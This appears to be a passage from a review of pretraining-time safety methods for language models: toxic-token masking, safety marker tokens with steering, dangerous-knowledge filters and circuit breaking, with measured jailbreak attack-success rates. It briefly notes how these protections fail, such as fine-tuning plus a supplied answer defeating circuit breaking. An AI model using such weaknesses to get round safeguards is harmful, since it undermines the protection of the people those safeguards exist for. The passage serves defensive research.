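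In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, recognition of toxic text improved steadily as the amount increased, under both ordinary training and masking, but toxic output rose much less with masking. The unlikelihood variant benefited less from the larger amounts. It also left the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text (a perplexity of 17.9), presumably because it discouraged a style of writing along with the insults.

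A second experiment tested whether a model can learn about something without naming it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the risky tokens. The model answered 3.5% of questions fully correctly before fine-tuning and 28.2% after ordinary training, which also led it to use an author's name in 34.3% of its answers. The masked model got 20.8% right and used a name in 4.1% of its answers, and the unlikelihood model got 22.3% right and used a name in 1.5%. Both models kept most of the knowledge, but only the names had been treated as risky. Masking a whole laboratory protocol would leave a model far less to learn from.

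SLUNG puts undesirable examples back into pretraining with labels, because a toxicity classifier determines which loss each token gets. Unlikelihood training in particular teaches the model which words the classifier flags, so it gives the model some supervised practice at recognising toxicity. Wang and colleagues added the toxic text only at the end of pretraining, and they leave open what would happen if a model trained this way from the start.

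### Marking the text as unsafe

Another option is to mark unsafe text in the training data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a corpus that had a special token, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", inserted at random places in every unsafe passage. The token took up 5% of the positions in those passages and never appeared in safe text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

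A model trained this way has a built-in detector, because the probability it gives to the marker as the next token is a score for the text so far. Maini and colleagues used this score to steer generation. At each step, their method takes several possible continuations, discards the half with the highest marker probability, and keeps the most likely of the rest. The method only has to rank the continuations, so the developer doesn't have to set a threshold. But when every continuation is harmful, it still discards only half of them.

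The measure was attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. All the models had some training in refusing and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics, which tends to make models refuse less often.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus unsafe text rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6% |
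| The same plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus essays on why the requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| The full method, with markers and steering | 8.4% |

Critics of filtering cite the second row. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. That may be right, but keeping only text with the best safety score also discards a lot of merely sensitive material, such as history.

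The marker did much less when it first appeared in fine-tuning, with attack success at about 30%, compared with about 8% when it was present from pretraining. The 8% model also seems to have benefited from the rewritten documents, refusals and essays, so the gap probably overstates the advantage of early marking. The drop from 20% to 8.4% in the table is a fairer estimate of what the markers and steering add together.

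None of this measures recognition directly. Sam, Goyal and colleagues later did that with probes on models trained with a similar marker. The method also depends on classifiers to decide which text gets the marker. Maini and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on 10,000 examples that a GPT-4 model had scored for safety, and took the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

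### Filters need negatives too

Developers who filter a corpus usually have labelled undesirable examples, because they needed them to build the filter. Chen and colleagues, who removed weapons-related text from pretraining data at Anthropic, compared six ways of scoring documents. Two were classifiers trained on labelled harmful and harmless text. Two compared an ordinary language model with a "canary" model that had been fine-tuned on harmful documents or had them in its prompt, and flagged a document if the canary gave it a much higher probability. This reverses the roles in the two-model ratio, since the specialised model is the one exposed to harmful text. A fifth searched for harmful names from a list. The sixth gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of written rules. It was the only method that needed neither examples nor a list, and it relied on whatever Claude had learned in pretraining.

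Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing these filters, so they used models to generate some. Claude answered harmless science questions, and a helpful-only version of it answered questions about weapons. On these documents the rule-following classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. On real pretraining data the smaller classifier did better. Filtering with it alone lowered accuracy on a test of weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. Adding the rule-following classifier as a second step cancelled the benefit, and accuracy rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones. A developer who tests a detector only on synthetic negatives also risks getting results that don't hold on real data.

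O'Brien and colleagues state that their method assumes labelled examples of the knowledge to be removed. They started from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from the first group, and the filter flagged every document containing at least two of them. This list caught 98% of the threat-related documents in a test set, but 42% to 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The stricter filter removed everything the list flagged, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The milder filter, used late in training, passed flagged documents to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples.

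Nearly all the labelled papers were in scientific prose, so O'Brien and colleagues worried that the classifier would miss the same knowledge in other kinds of writing. They had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news articles, which is another use for invented negatives. They also mixed documents with deliberately false biology into the last stage of training, hoping to make the model's ignorance harder to undo, but the filtered models often scored higher on the tests of dangerous knowledge. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

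A developer can therefore hide undesirable examples from the language model and still train a separate detector on them. The filter that removes the examples is already close to being such a detector. Chen and colleagues' small classifier is built the same way as the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues use to guard a chatbot. It would need adapting from web documents to prompts, but the labelled examples already exist. The detector also helps where filtering alone is weak, because it can be trained to block dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

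O'Brien and colleagues also tried a remedy inside the model called "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model on harmful text to disrupt how it processes such text internally. Filtered models with this extra training could no longer answer questions about biological threats even when the prompt contained the answer. But the training again required a set of harmful documents, and the protection failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

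### Choosing a substitute

| Substitute | Where undesirable text comes in | What the developer assumes | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Nowhere by design | Undesirable text looks more like the outliers than like acceptable text | False alarms on short questions fell from 43.5% to 0.8% |
| Invented examples | The generator's pretraining | The generator knows the undesirable class and imitates it well | A guarded chatbot refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts |
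| Unsorted pool | The pool, without labels | The pool has enough undesirable text, and the known acceptable texts are a fair sample | The ideal ranking, given unlimited data |
| SLUNG | Pretraining, as context for other text | A classifier can find the risky passages, and reading them doesn't teach the model to write them | Better recognition than ordinary training on the same text, with less toxic output |
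| Safety markers | Pretraining, with a label | A classifier can find the unsafe passages, and the marker carries over to new kinds of harm | Attack success fell from 20% to 8.4%, with steering |
| Separate detector | The detector's training only | Harmful prompts resemble the labelled examples, and nobody can switch the detector off | A word list caught 98% of threat-related documents |

For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the separate detector is probably the best option, because it can learn from real examples that stay out of the language model's training data. But anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the detector, so the developer has to choose between a filtered model with less knowledge and a model trained with SLUNG or markers, which may recognise more. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works for precise knowledge but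 not for propensities, filtering is the safer choice for dangerous technical knowledge, and SLUNG or markers make more sense for abuse.
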